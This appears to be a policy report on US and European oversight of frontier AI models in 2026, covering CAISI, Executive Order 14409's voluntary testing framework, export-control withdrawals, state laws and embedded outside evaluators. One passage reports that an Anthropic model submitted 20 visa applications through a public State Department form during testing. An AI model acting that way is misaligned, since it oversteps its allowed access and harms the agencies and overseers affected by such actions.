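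In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director, and other staff have left. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

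The administration has also renamed the agency again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". In October the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

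Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might now alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the center influence and money. Both could be right, but nobody outside the government can check whether the findings have changed as long as the center publishes nothing.

### Trump's own order on frontier models

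On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity. He had been due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some officials had publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the May draft and the final order ruled out such a system.

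Trump gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified set of benchmarks for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies had the same 60 days to create a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose "trusted partners" who would get it early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

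The government's access lasts up to 30 days. The order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), counts those days back from release to "other trusted partners", though news reports tend to describe the access as a preview before public release. If a company plans to give a covered model to a few banks and hospitals on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, two months before the public.

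| | 2023 order | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary or compulsory | Compulsory above the computing thresholds | Voluntary |
| What the government gets | Information, including the results of companies' own red-teaming | Access to the model itself |
| Dangers | Biological weapons, hacking, influencing events, self-replication | Hacking and other cyber abilities |
| Timing | Regular reports, not tied to release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |

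When a company takes part in Trump's scheme, officials can see more than they could under Biden's order, because they can run their own tests instead of reading about the company's. The Congressional Research Service expects that they may also ask about the company's red-teaming results. But companies can decline to take part, and the scheme covers a much narrower range of dangers than the order did. It would not cover a model that gave excellent advice on growing anthrax but was poor at hacking, though CAISI might still test that model under one of the separate agreements.

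CAISI had announced its 40-odd evaluations four weeks before Trump's order, but some law firms overstated how new federal testing was. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* treats the order as the start of federal testing of what advanced AI can do in security. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation".

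### Is it licensing in practice?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, recounts both episodes and argues that they amount to licensing. If the government can take one company's best models off the market, and another company holds back a release when asked, then companies need the government's permission in practice, whatever the order says.

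In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) describes the framework as a way of evaluating which frontier models "can be released", and says that Trump is regulating AI while loudly opposing regulation.

The administration says the scheme is voluntary. In section 3(c) of the order, Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In September he promised that the government would not limit AI development (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

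But section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorizes. It does not affect agencies' powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department could therefore act against Anthropic under export controls without contradicting the order.

"Licensing" still seems too strong to me for the whole system, since a licensing system normally has an application, published criteria and a decision that the applicant can challenge. Companies face a voluntary review backed by the possibility of compulsory action, which may be less predictable than a license. In June 2026, Trump's Commerce Department used a power it found in export-control law to withdraw models, so the government still had some control over AI releases after the revocation.

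### A framework the public can't read

An official said on 3 August that the administration had finalized the voluntary framework. The White House did not release the document, its testing metrics or a start date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

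The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and by mid-September had received 132 pages of records, which Marcus said revealed the framework only "very partly". That month, the two sides agreed on producing documents. But in early November the White House's cyber office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore don't know what score makes a model "covered", or what officials do when a model reaches it.

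Two later steps added promises and demands, but no published test results. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which each company would set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

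The tone changed ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form during testing. The White House's Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to report such incidents immediately and repair the damage, and called this "not optional", according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force did not say what would happen to a company that failed to report an incident, and its statement cited no statute. The demand covers only incidents, so a company does not have to report that its model did badly in a safety test if the model harmed nobody.

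### What the law requires

No federal law generally requires companies to test frontier models before release. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service described such a requirement as an option Congress might consider. It mentioned a pending bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require testing for certain models. The binding duties come from states and Europe.

| Law | Who is covered | What they owe | To whom | Applies from |
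|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework, summaries of risk assessments for new models, and reports of serious incidents | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services for incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers, defined much as in California | Similar disclosures, and incident reports within 72 hours | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
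| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations, on the EU market | Model evaluations, including red-teaming; risk reduction; reports of serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

The EU's AI Act legally requires testing, which the 2023 order did not. Under Article 55, providers must evaluate their models, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", or red-teaming. The requirement applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe, and its computing threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

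Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. European officials can therefore demand evidence that American officials can only request under the voluntary framework. The public benefits less because the law does not require companies to publish their full test results.

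California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, but it does not prescribe particular tests. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

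SB 53 legally requires some of what companies used to promise voluntarily. xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card about six months before the law took effect. A similar launch today would probably violate the law if the company and model were above its size thresholds. But a company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law would not necessarily have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

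The Trump administration opposes many state AI rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge them in court. But he can't repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. Congress has tried to override state AI rules before, and in late September Duball described it as still at an impasse over AI legislation. By then, people suing OpenAI over a hacking incident were invoking SB 53.

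### Evaluators inside the companies

Some of the closest outside scrutiny now comes from private organizations. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

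OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators can examine what a system card leaves out, such as how hard the company tried to find a problem. Unlike the companies' own staff, they can also tell the public when they disagree with the company's conclusions. But they have access because Anthropic and OpenAI invited them, and a delay in reporting a finding could matter a great deal if people are already using the model.
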